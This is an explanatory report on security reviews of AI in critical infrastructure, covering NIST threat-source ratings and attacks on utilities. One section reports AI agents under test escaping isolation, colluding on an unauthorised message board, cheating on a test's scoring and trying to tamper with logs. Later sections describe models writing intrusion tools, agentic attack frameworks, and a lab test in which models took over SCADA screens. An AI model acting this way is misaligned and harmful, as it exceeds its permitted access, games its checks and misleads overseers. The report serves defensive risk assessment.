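# Security reviews of AI in critical infrastructure: threat sources, vulnerabilities and reassessment

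## What critical infrastructure is, where it uses AI, and what a security review does

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as power grids, water supplies, hospitals and railways, that a country cannot lose without serious harm to its security, economy, public health or safety. The public and private organisations that run these systems, called operators, have used statistical software for many years. Some now also use artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from data, for instance to forecast when a machine will break down. Attackers use AI against operators too. In a security review, an operator assesses and documents what could harm a system, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and what to do about it.

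### Sectors, operators and agencies

US agencies use a definition of critical infrastructure that Congress passed in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety, regardless of who owns them or what technology they use. Officials found the definition hard to apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and it included petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear power plants.

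Federal policy sorts infrastructure into 16 sectors and gives each a lead department or agency, called its sector risk management agency. The Department of Homeland Security is the sole lead for eight: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, emergency services, information technology, and nuclear reactors, materials and waste. It shares transportation with the Department of Transportation, and government services and facilities with the General Services Administration. The Environmental Protection Agency leads water and wastewater, the Department of Energy leads energy, and Health and Human Services leads health care. The Treasury leads financial services, the Department of Agriculture leads food and agriculture, and the Department of Defense leads the defence industrial base.

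Homeland Security does its share of this work through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 and which also coordinates protection across all the sectors. The list of 16 sectors dates from a 2013 presidential directive, cited in CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, and a 2024 White House memorandum kept it. CISA's coming rule on reporting cyber incidents uses the same list, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The sectors are broad, and CISA has estimated that the rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*. These may include large retailers, as part of the commercial facilities sector.

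Private companies own much of this infrastructure. Successive administrations have favoured an arrangement in which each operator has final responsibility for assessing and reducing the risk to its own assets. The agencies share information and offer help, mostly on a voluntary basis; CISA, for example, has offered free vulnerability scans. In March 2025 Homeland Security ended the legal framework that had let companies and agencies confer in confidence since 2006. According to press reports in early 2026, a replacement was being prepared.

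The public has a stake in these private decisions because one operator's failure can spread. The Congressional Research Service gives an example from Michigan. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small rural natural gas pumping station set off an explosion. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the whole gas distribution system from collapsing, and carmakers temporarily halted production. The utility, Consumers Energy, investigated and found no fault in its maintenance. It concluded that high winds had made a routine venting of gas dangerous.

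### Operational technology, safety and security

Gas networks, water works and power plants depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. Information technology (IT), its office counterpart, stores and moves information. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stresses in its 2023 guide to OT security that OT software acts directly on the physical world. A fault in a pump controller, unlike one in a billing system, can burst a pipe or leave a town without water.

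In a water tank's control system, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC compares the reading with the level engineers have set and starts or stops the pump. The pump changes the water level, and the sensor sends a new reading. Engineers call this a closed loop. Staff monitor many such loops at once through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings from distant sites and carries commands back to them. Staff work at a human-machine interface, a control-room screen with gauges, alarms and buttons. Operators of electricity grids, pipelines, railways and wastewater systems all use SCADA.

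Early OT had some protection from its isolation, since it ran on special hardware and used its own communication protocols. Operators have since given up much of that isolation by adopting ordinary computers, operating systems and network protocols, partly to connect plants with company offices and let staff work remotely. An intruder who reaches OT can change commands or alarm thresholds, or feed false readings to the control room so that staff take the wrong action.

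In this field, safety means that the equipment meant to keep a process from injuring people or wrecking property works correctly (functional safety). Security means protecting information and systems against unauthorised access, alteration or disruption. A secure pumping station is still unsafe if its pressure relief valve is stuck. The two aims sometimes conflict. For example, a password that keeps strangers off a control screen may delay a worker who needs to stop a pump. For OT, NIST typically ranks integrity (nobody has tampered with the data or commands) and availability (the system runs when people need it) ahead of confidentiality, and treats safety as the overriding priority. It also advises operators to test a software patch under field conditions before installing it, because a patch that stops the controller can stop the pump.

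### Where AI sits in an industrial site

Engineers map an industrial site with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in layers from the machinery up to the company's offices. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance for operators from nine agencies in seven countries, places examples of AI in these layers.

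| Purdue level | What is there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Readings from the sensors supply the data that train AI models |
| 1: local control | PLCs and similar controllers | A small pre-trained model on the controller detects abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA systems and control screens for one process | A model picks up early signs of a fault and warns staff |
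| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | A model predicts which machines will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Language-model assistants and AI agents help with business processes |

The agencies mixed established uses with potential ones, so the table is no measure of how common each use is.

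Levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive models, which are programs that have learned patterns from past data. They take in measurements such as temperature and vibration and return a number or a label, such as the probability that a bearing will fail within a month. Large language models, which take in text and produce text, are used mainly on the business network, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the plant. Engineers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same question can produce different answers, some of which may be plausible but false. An AI agent is software, built on a language model or another kind of AI, that takes actions through tools and accounts. For example, an agent could place an order for a spare part that an assistant might only draft.

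The harm a wrong output can do depends on how the output is used. A maintenance forecast at level 3 goes to a planner, who can question it and have the machine inspected. A model at level 1 may directly influence how a pump is controlled, and CISA and its partners warn that problems there can escalate before staff notice them. An agent in the business network is further removed from the pump, but that separation doesn't protect the pump if the agent's account has access to plant systems.

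Operators do not always decide where AI is used. Some vendors now build it into OT devices, and some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. A utility that buys a replacement controller can therefore end up with an AI model and a new internet connection it had not planned for.

### What a review does, step by step

US reviewers have a common vocabulary in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). A threat source is whoever or whatever can cause harm. NIST distinguishes four types: hostile attacks, human errors, failures of the organisation's own equipment or software, and disasters or outages beyond its control. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source can exploit or set off by accident. Likelihood is the probability that the harmful event occurs, and impact is how bad the consequences would be. Risk combines likelihood and impact, which reviewers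 can write as

risk = *f*(likelihood, impact).

NIST leaves the function *f* open. Some organisations multiply numerical scores, and others combine words such as "low" and "high".

The guide sets out four steps: frame the risk, assess it, respond to it, and monitor it. To see how they connect, suppose that a water utility wants software that gives 30 days' warning of pump failures. The model would read temperature and vibration records from the historian and send forecasts to the maintenance planners. This case is adapted from a fictional example in the joint guidance on AI in OT, in which software gives the same warning for an industrial generator.

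The utility first frames the risk by writing down what the review covers (the model, the sensors, the data historian and the planners who rely on the forecasts), what it assumes, and how much harm it will tolerate. For example, it might accept a pump being out of service for a week, but not a loss of pressure to customers.

In the assessment, the reviewers list threat sources: an intruder who tampers with the records, a technician who logs a repair against the wrong pump, a sensor that wears out, and a flood. They also find a vulnerability. The model was trained on data from before the utility began fitting new impellers, the rotating parts that push the water. The new impellers vibrate differently, so the model's forecasts get worse, a loss of accuracy that engineers call model drift. The harmful event is a missed warning, and its likelihood is high because the utility is changing impellers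 at every station. The impact depends on the station. The risk is low where a standby pump starts automatically, because a missed warning leads to an unplanned repair. The same defect is a high risk where a single pump supplies a hospital, which could lose its water.

The fictional generator assessment lists only one risk of a wrong forecast, which is that staff would replace equipment too early and waste money. For the pump, failing to predict a breakdown is worse, and a reviewer who copied the published example would leave out that risk.

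The utility then responds to the risk at each station. At the station with the standby pump, it may accept the risk. At the hospital's station, it could retrain the model on new data and keep up manual inspections in the meantime, or stop using the model. Staff then check that these measures are in place and working, and watch for changes that would invalidate the assessment. If the utility later moves the standby pump elsewhere, the low rating will be wrong even though the AI has not changed. NIST describes the validity of any assessment as "bounded in time" for this kind of reason.

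A rating's accuracy also depends on the quality of the data and the skill of the reviewers. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise. It requires no particular format or level of detail, but it advises reviewers to record their reasons for each value so that other experts can check the result and later reviews can be compared with it.

### The three official categories of AI risk

Since late 2023 the US government has sorted AI risks to infrastructure into three categories. They appear in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), on how federal agencies had assessed AI risks in their sectors.

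- **Attacks using AI.** People use AI to plan, automate or scale up a physical attack or cyberattack. The target need not contain any AI. An attacker might have a language model write a convincing email that tricks a pump technician into giving away a password.
- **Attacks targeting AI systems.** Someone manipulates the AI that supports the infrastructure, for example by altering vibration records so that the utility's model classes a worn bearing as healthy.
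- **Failures in AI design and implementation.** Deficiencies in how people plan, build or run an AI system make it malfunction or behave in unintended ways. The pump model that went on giving forecasts after the impeller change belongs here.

Failures in AI design and implementation can happen without an attacker. CISA kept all three categories in the fuller guidelines it issued in April 2024 and, as SecurityWeek reported, told operators to apply them to their own circumstances because AI risks are "highly contextual". The categories can overlap in a single incident. For example, an intruder might use AI to find a way into a utility's network and then tamper with a model that is poorly designed and therefore easy to alter.

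Reviewers who look only for intruders would miss the drifting pump model, because no one broke in. Catching it takes someone who knows that the impellers have changed and how that affects the vibration readings. For OT security in general, NIST recommends a team that includes a control engineer, a control system operator, IT and network security specialists, a manager and a member of the physical security department. It also advises the team to consult the control system vendor.

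## Who and what can cause harm: the threat sources a review lists

A review team begins its assessment by listing threat sources, and any omission affects the final rating. NIST lets reviewers drop a harmful event from the assessment when they have identified no attacker capable of causing it, so overlooking one attacker can lead them to drop several events. Reviewers draw on public and classified threat reports, incident reports and their own earlier assessments. For each threat source, they record where the information came from and whether the threat source is in scope.

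### Four types, and how reviewers rate them

NIST divides threat sources into four types: adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental. Adversarial sources are people, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers. Accidental sources are users and administrators who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are equipment or software that fails through age, exhausted resources or unexpected operating conditions. Environmental sources include floods, fires, and telephone or power outages.

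Different types of threat source can cause the same event. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline. An outsider may have flooded it with traffic, an administrator may have shut it down out of malice or by mistake, its hardware may have failed, or the power may have gone out. A spare server helps if the hardware fails, but it does little against an administrator who can switch off both.

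For accidental, structural and environmental sources, reviewers rate the range of effects, from minimal (few computers, none of them critical) to sweeping (almost all computers). They estimate likelihood from past records and other data. Attackers make choices, so NIST has reviewers rate their capability, intent and targeting instead. The table condenses NIST's descriptions and gives scores from its ten-point scale.

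| Level | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (10) | Very sophisticated and well resourced; can sustain continuous, coordinated attacks | Wants to cripple or destroy a core function | Persistently pursues one organisation, down to particular employees and suppliers |
| High (8) | Sophisticated, with significant resources | Wants to impede critical parts of a core function, or to be in a position to do so later | Persistently pursues one organisation's most valuable functions and key staff |
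| Moderate (5) | Moderate skill and resources | Wants particular sensitive information, or a foothold from which to disrupt computers | Uses public information to pursue particular high-value organisations |
| Low (2) | Limited skill and resources | Wants information or disruption and does not mind being noticed | Looks for easy targets within a class of organisations |
| Very low (0) | Very limited skill and resources | Wants to disrupt or deface and does not mind being noticed | May have no particular target |

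NIST gives no formula for combining the three ratings. Reviewers use them to judge how likely an attack is within a stated period, such as the next year. They also have to allow for threat shifting, NIST's term for attackers changing their method, timing or target in response to a safeguard. A utility can therefore face more risk because its neighbours have improved their defences.

### What attackers want from infrastructure

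Some states want to be able to shut down another country's services in a crisis. The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials attribute to the Chinese government. In February 2024 CISA published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* with other US agencies and partners in four allied countries. The US agencies concluded "with high confidence" that the group was positioning itself in office networks so that it could later move into OT and disrupt it. They had confirmed intrusions in the communications, energy, transport and water sectors, and found signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. It typically stole passwords, studied the network and then did very little, which is unusual for spies. In one confirmed case it reached a control system and could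 have moved to a second.

This behaviour matches NIST's description of high intent, which covers attackers who maintain a presence for future use and take great care to avoid detection. Targeting is harder for a single utility to judge. The agencies found that some victims were small organisations with limited security that served larger organisations or key locations, so a small water company that supplies a port can't rate targeting as low just because of the company's size.

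Evidence since then has supported both lower and higher threat ratings for Volt Typhoon. In July 2025, officials from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI said that the group had "really failed" to persist in US networks, according to SC Media's *China-linked Salt Typhoon infiltrated state National Guard network*. A reviewer who lowered the rating on that basis would soon have had to raise it. The OT security company Dragos reported that a group it considers "highly correlated" with Volt Typhoon had spent 2025 inside US utilities and had reached the control loops of industrial processes, according to press coverage reposted by SoylentNews.

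In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the threat research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, revealed that Volt Typhoon had hidden its intrusions for about three years behind a constantly changing chain of hijacked devices. The lab's researchers had notified hundreds of victims, some in the water and energy sectors, but cautioned that their observations were not "a complete census", according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). The findings justify a high capability rating, but a particular utility would have to search its own network to learn whether it is among the victims. Its staff could start with the products that manage many devices at once, which the group has repeatedly broken into, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026).

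Other states attack without waiting for a crisis. Dragos blamed the cyberattacks on Poland's power grid in December 2025 on a group that overlaps with a Russian military intelligence unit. States also hire companies to hack for them. US officials say that QTFY, a hacking group run from a private front company in China, has worked for the Chinese government and targeted utilities and hospitals, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. A reviewer who classified such a company as an ordinary criminal group would underestimate its resources.

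Criminals mostly want money, and they know that an operator whose service cannot stop for long is under pressure to pay. In May 2021 a gang encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and demanded a ransom. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, paid about $4.4 million, and began restarting the pipeline five days after the attack. On NIST's scale the gang's intent would be low or moderate, because it did not want to cut off the fuel. The consequences were still severe, which is why reviewers rate impact separately from intent.

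Hacktivists want publicity for a political cause. In November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers took over a PLC at a water pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and put an anti-Israeli message on its screen. Staff ran the station by hand. The attackers had looked for controllers made by an Israeli company, so their targeting was low on NIST's scale, but a utility with an exposed controller of that make was still likely to be attacked. US agencies linked the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, so a group labelled "hacktivist" may have a state's resources. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the same group and another claimed responsibility for an attack on Minnesota water systems in July 2026, although the official US notice on that summer's attacks named no culprit.

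A low capability rating can also become outdated because AI now helps people with little skill carry out attacks. In *SoK*, a survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) criticise threat lists organised by type of attacker because they leave out how AI changes what each type can do.

Insiders may act out of revenge, for money or on someone else's behalf. NIST separates ordinary insiders from trusted and privileged ones, and warns that an attacker may place someone inside the organisation. In 2000 Vitek Boden used radio equipment to interfere with sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia, after the local council turned him down for a job. Hundreds of thousands of litres of raw sewage ran into parks and rivers. Boden had worked for the contractor that installed the controls but never for the council, so a reviewer who listed only current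 employees would have missed him. An insider with modest skills can deserve a high capability rating, because NIST counts opportunity as part of capability.

A supplier can be hostile, or an attacker can corrupt its products before delivery. In 2017 Russian military hackers planted destructive software, later named NotPetya, in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread far beyond Ukraine and stopped work at port terminals run by the Danish shipping company Maersk. Reviewers at Maersk could reasonably have rated the risk of Russian targeting as low, and the company would still have been hit. Governments also worry about the equipment itself. According to *China’s hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026), an opinion column from Blaze Media, the White House declared a national emergency on 26 August 2026 over foreign-made equipment for the bulk power grid and gave officials the power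 to block purchases. AI adds more suppliers, such as those that provide models, training data and updates.

### Mistakes, faulty readings and outages

Harm without an attacker often has several sources at once. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint US-Canadian task force found that an analyst at a regional grid coordinator had fixed a problem in a monitoring tool and forgotten to turn its automatic updates back on. At an Ohio utility, the alarm software failed without warning, so control-room staff did not realise that they were losing power lines, some of which had sagged into overgrown trees. A reviewer would list the analyst's lapse as accidental and the alarm failure as structural, and each would look minor if rated alone.

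Sensors can mislead staff and software without breaking down completely. In December 2005 a level gauge stuck on a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England while petrol was still flowing in. A separate cut-off switch also failed, and the tank overflowed and caused an explosion. An AI model fed by a stuck gauge would receive a steady, plausible reading and might classify the tank as normal. Reviewers who assess only the model would miss this threat source, so they also need to list the sensors that supply its data.

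A vendor outage can fall under either of two NIST types of threat source. If a cloud company that hosts an operator's AI service goes offline, the outage is environmental because its cause lies outside the operator's control. If a vendor's faulty update crashes the operator's own machines, the outage is structural because software failed. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed such an update and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at airlines and hospitals. The two types need different safeguards. A second internet connection may help with some cloud outages, but the defence against a bad update is to try it on a few machines first.

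Staff may also trust an automated system too much, which researchers call automation bias. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals and maintenance records. An attacker corrupts one of these documents, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired controller, short of time, accepts the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure. The attacker is an adversarial threat source and the controller's acceptance is an accidental one, which could lead to the same action if the assistant gave a wrong recommendation with no attacker present. Reviewers therefore have reason to list overreliance separately, especially where staff rarely practise working without the AI.

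### AI agents that exceed their task

According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported cases in 2026 of AI agents under test entering the real systems of other organisations.

The largest known incident took place in July, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in environments it meant to keep isolated. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They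 judged that the agents' main aim was to learn how OpenAI scored the test. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents had worked out how to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI dated the incident to 7–13 July and disclosed it on 21 July.

The known cases may be a small part of the total. Johnson reported that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

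OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Forkast (2026) reported that Anthropic at first called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks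 recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and arranged for METR to investigate independently.

These agents fit NIST's types badly. They are not people or organisations seeking to exploit a victim, as the adversarial type requires, or employees who made mistakes in their daily work. Their software had not worn out or run short of resources. To Hugging Face, however, the incident looked like an attack by a skilled outsider.

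Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos treats the incidents as accidents. He called the Hugging Face break-in more a containment story than an attacker story, and argued that long-established security practices still decide the outcome (McKerchar, 2026). Someone had connected the Claude models to the internet by mistake, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that it builds into its released models. A reviewer who accepts this reading would treat an agent like an error-prone administrator, rate the range of effects by what its accounts can reach, and estimate likelihood from past records. Anthropic found its first three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. Those 141,006 were runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet, so the rate does not show how often a model with a working connection misused it. The reviewer would lower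 the rating once the operator confirmed that its agent was isolated.

Other evidence supports treating the agents more like adversaries. In the Hugging Face attack, agents pooled their work and tried to alter records. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Misconfiguration cannot explain this incident, because the model had internet access by design.

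On this reading, the reviewer would rate capability, intent and targeting, although intent is hard to score because the agents were trying to get a test result and showed no evident hostility to Hugging Face. Targeting would depend on the task, since any system that holds something useful for it could become a target. The reviewer would also allow for threat shifting, in which an agent switches to another route when one is closed, so closing one route would lower the rating only a little. The reviewer could not count two agents as independent checks on each other, and would treat logs that an agent can alter as weak evidence of what it had done. A maintenance agent with an account on plant systems would be listed with the privileged insiders.

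Treating the incidents as accidents explains how the Claude models came to have a connection, but not what they did with it. In October 2026 CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department addressed both in voluntary guidance for AI developers. The agencies wrote that the incidents showed the importance of traditional security and also raised "novel considerations", mainly because of the agents' autonomy and hacking ability, as Johnson reported.

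A reviewer can complete the list without settling the question. NIST allows organisations to annotate its threat source types, so a reviewer can give AI agents their own entry, rate them on both scales, and use the more serious result until there is evidence about the cause. According to The Decoder, METR has said that such evidence should cover which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether their training had reinforced the behaviour. An operator can ask its vendor the same questions.

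| Threat source | Typical entry | Evidence that would raise the rating | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State preparing for a crisis | Internet-facing network equipment, then stolen staff accounts | Intrusion at a similar utility; a customer of military importance | A thorough search that finds no intruder, with logs that go back far enough |
| Criminals | Business network | Billing or scheduling systems without which the plant must stop | A successful drill in running the plant without the business network |
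| Hacktivists | Controllers exposed to the internet | A political dispute involving the country or the maker of the equipment | An outside scan that finds no exposed devices |
| Insiders | Valid accounts, keys or specialist knowledge | Former staff or contractors whose access still works | Prompt removal of access; two people needed for critical changes |
| Compromised supplier | Updates, components or remote maintenance | A break-in at the supplier; updates that install themselves | Tests of each update on a separate system |
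| Operator error | Routine changes and repairs | Near misses; recent changes to staff or procedures | Records showing that colleagues catch mistakes before they take effect |
| Bad sensor data | Worn, stuck or badly calibrated instruments | Readings that disagree with manual measurements | A second, independent sensor that agrees |
| Vendor outage | Cloud services and faulty updates | A growing number of tasks that need the vendor's service | A timed test in which staff worked without the service |
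| Overreliance on automation | Recommendations that staff accept unchecked | Staff who accept deliberately wrong advice in an exercise | Exercises in which staff notice and reject it |
| AI agent exceeding its task | Accounts, tools and network connections given to the agent | Attempts to get around a block; a similar incident with the same model | An outside investigation that finds the cause and confirms the remedy |

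## What AI adds to attacks on infrastructure: incidents and laboratory tests

A reviewer who rates an attacker's capability now has to decide how much AI adds to it. Incidents show what attackers have done with AI, but investigators can seldom tell what the same people would have managed without it. Laboratory researchers can follow a model through an entire attack, but they choose the target, the rules and what counts as success. Nearly all the detailed evidence on infrastructure dates from 2026, and much of it comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe.

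### The intrusion at a Mexican water utility

The fullest record of an attacker using AI against a utility comes from Mexico. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports that an unidentified intruder broke into 11 government organisations and a municipal water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at the cybersecurity company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos to examine the intrusion at the utility, which serves the Monterrey area. Investigators rarely have such material. A victim usually sees only what happened on its own network, which may not show whether a person or a program chose each step.

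Dragos reviewed more than 350 files, most of them AI-written attack scripts. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and repair the attack tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and produce reports in Spanish. The techniques were already public, but the speed stood out to Dragos because Claude produced in hours tools that would traditionally have taken days or weeks.

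In January 2026, after the intruder had entered the utility's office network, Claude surveyed the network and found a server that linked it to the plant's control systems. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in OT and no real knowledge of it, but Claude classified the server as a valuable target, read the vendor's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords on the login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder had reached the control systems.

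Dragos concluded that current models gave attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and it was not seeing autonomous AI disrupt infrastructure in real cases. But it found that AI makes OT more visible to people already inside an office network. Claude recognised the server's importance within hours, while someone mapping the network by hand would usually take much longer. Reviewers can therefore no longer assume that an intruder who is stealing data will overlook the industrial systems.

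This is a single case, and AI was not essential to all of it. AI did the vast majority of the technical work, but the intruder breached several of the victims manually, according to Gambit's findings as Cybersecurity Dive reported them. Dragos sells monitoring software for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that firewalls, patches and password changes are no longer enough without monitoring. It may be right, but at this utility the intruder did not get past the login page.

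### AI-written scripts for industrial controllers

In August 2026, US agencies warned of attackers who set out to break into industrial controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) is a joint advisory, numbered AA26-231A, from NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. The attackers, whom the agencies did not identify, looked for Siemens controllers exposed to the internet and used AI to write scripts for breaking into them, which they disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. Their main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

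The agencies judged that the attackers were probably scouting and practising. They were refining their techniques on particular models and reading data from controllers to learn about the sites. They also wrote data to controllers, possibly to test their tools or prepare for later disruption. The advisory contains no case in which these scripts damaged equipment or cut off service. Nobody has publicly attributed the summer's attacks on US water systems to AI either, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*.

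The agencies went further than Dragos had on the question of skill, writing that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts for industrial systems. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks gave one reason in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026). Attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its technical manuals before attacking it, but a language model can now explain the device to them.

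The weaknesses were familiar: outdated software, default passwords, and controllers exposed to the internet. The agencies published no count of affected sites and did not explain how they established that AI wrote the scripts, so outsiders cannot measure how much AI helped. Operators can still check whether their own controllers are exposed. The agencies warned that owners may not realise that they are, particularly where an outside contractor has remote access.

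### Agentic attack tools

By the autumn, attackers were also using AI agents to carry out several stages of an intrusion. CISA calls the software behind this an agentic offensive framework. It connects a language model to hacking tools and lets agents work through an attack, from finding a weakness to stealing data. One example, ARTEX, began as an open-source tool for testing an organisation's defences with its permission. According to Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, the user types in a target and an objective in plain language, and the software plans the work, retries when blocked, and follows several routes at once.

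CISA reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 30 November, that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It did not give a number, as MeriTalk pointed out. The alert also does not break the incidents down by sector, so a reviewer cannot tell how many victims were utilities or whether any attacker reached OT.

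On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also reported a marked rise in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. It found that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. It considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported. A campaign can target a sector without getting into any operator's network, so this warning is evidence of attempts more than of harm.

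In November, an FBI notice described ARTEX intrusions that went from initial targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. The same notice linked the tool to the October compromise of the software company ConnectWise, after which attackers tried to sign in at more than 2,250 customer organisations, according to The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026). The three hours do not include any move from office computers to a plant.

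AI agents have also carried out a long intrusion with little human help. In July 2026 they mapped 21 connected government systems in Taiwan, took control of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack. The case does not contradict Dragos' assessment that autonomous attacks were not yet happening, because that assessment dates from May and concerned industrial systems. But it makes it harder to assume that the same will not happen at a utility.

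Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that these frameworks currently give up stealth for speed. CISA advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools. Being easy to detect matters less to an extortion gang, which will announce itself anyway, than to a group like Volt Typhoon, which needs to stay hidden for years. The lack of stealth comes from the current tools, though, not from AI in general. In the Siemens case, the attackers took care to make their scripts look legitimate.

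### Booz Allen's test on a model factory

Incident reports do not show how much of an industrial attack AI could carry out if given the chance. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm, published preliminary results on this question on 6 October 2026. Its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, imitated a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real PLCs, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The network had separate office, intermediate and production zones and no connection to the outside world.

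The testers gave two unnamed models the network boundaries and some general instructions, but no source code, engineering documents or specialist guidance, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The models had to stop for human approval before they exploited a vulnerability or did anything with a physical effect. They met all eight objectives. In one run they went from a compromised perimeter to acting inside the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026) gives the same figure. The timing seems to have started after the perimeter was compromised, so the figure excludes the time an attacker would need to breach it.

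The models' recovery from mistakes is more informative than the fastest time. In the SCADA test, a model changed the wrong version of the operators' control screen. When nothing happened on the displays, it worked out which version was in use, rewrote its attack and took over the screens. It also found a gateway with open, logged-in connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. It could therefore have sent commands to the machinery while, in its words, making "the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, rightly points out that the model inferred this ability and did not deceive a real operator with false measurements.

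Firewalls and network separation slowed the models, a controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting stopped them from starting a motor remotely. In other cases the models found a different route. They relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own commands, which a skilled engineer could also have used.

The eight successes show that the models could do these things, but not how often they would fail in real plants. Booz Allen chose both the goals and the factory, and nobody outside the company has repeated the test. The human approvals also make the results hard to interpret. Waiting for a person probably lengthened the runs, but that person could also have stopped a harmful mistake before it ended one. Booz Allen has an interest in the subject, since it sells AI products for cyber defence and, according to ExecutiveBiz, wants enforceable security deadlines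 for particular sectors.

### Attack plans and a single controller

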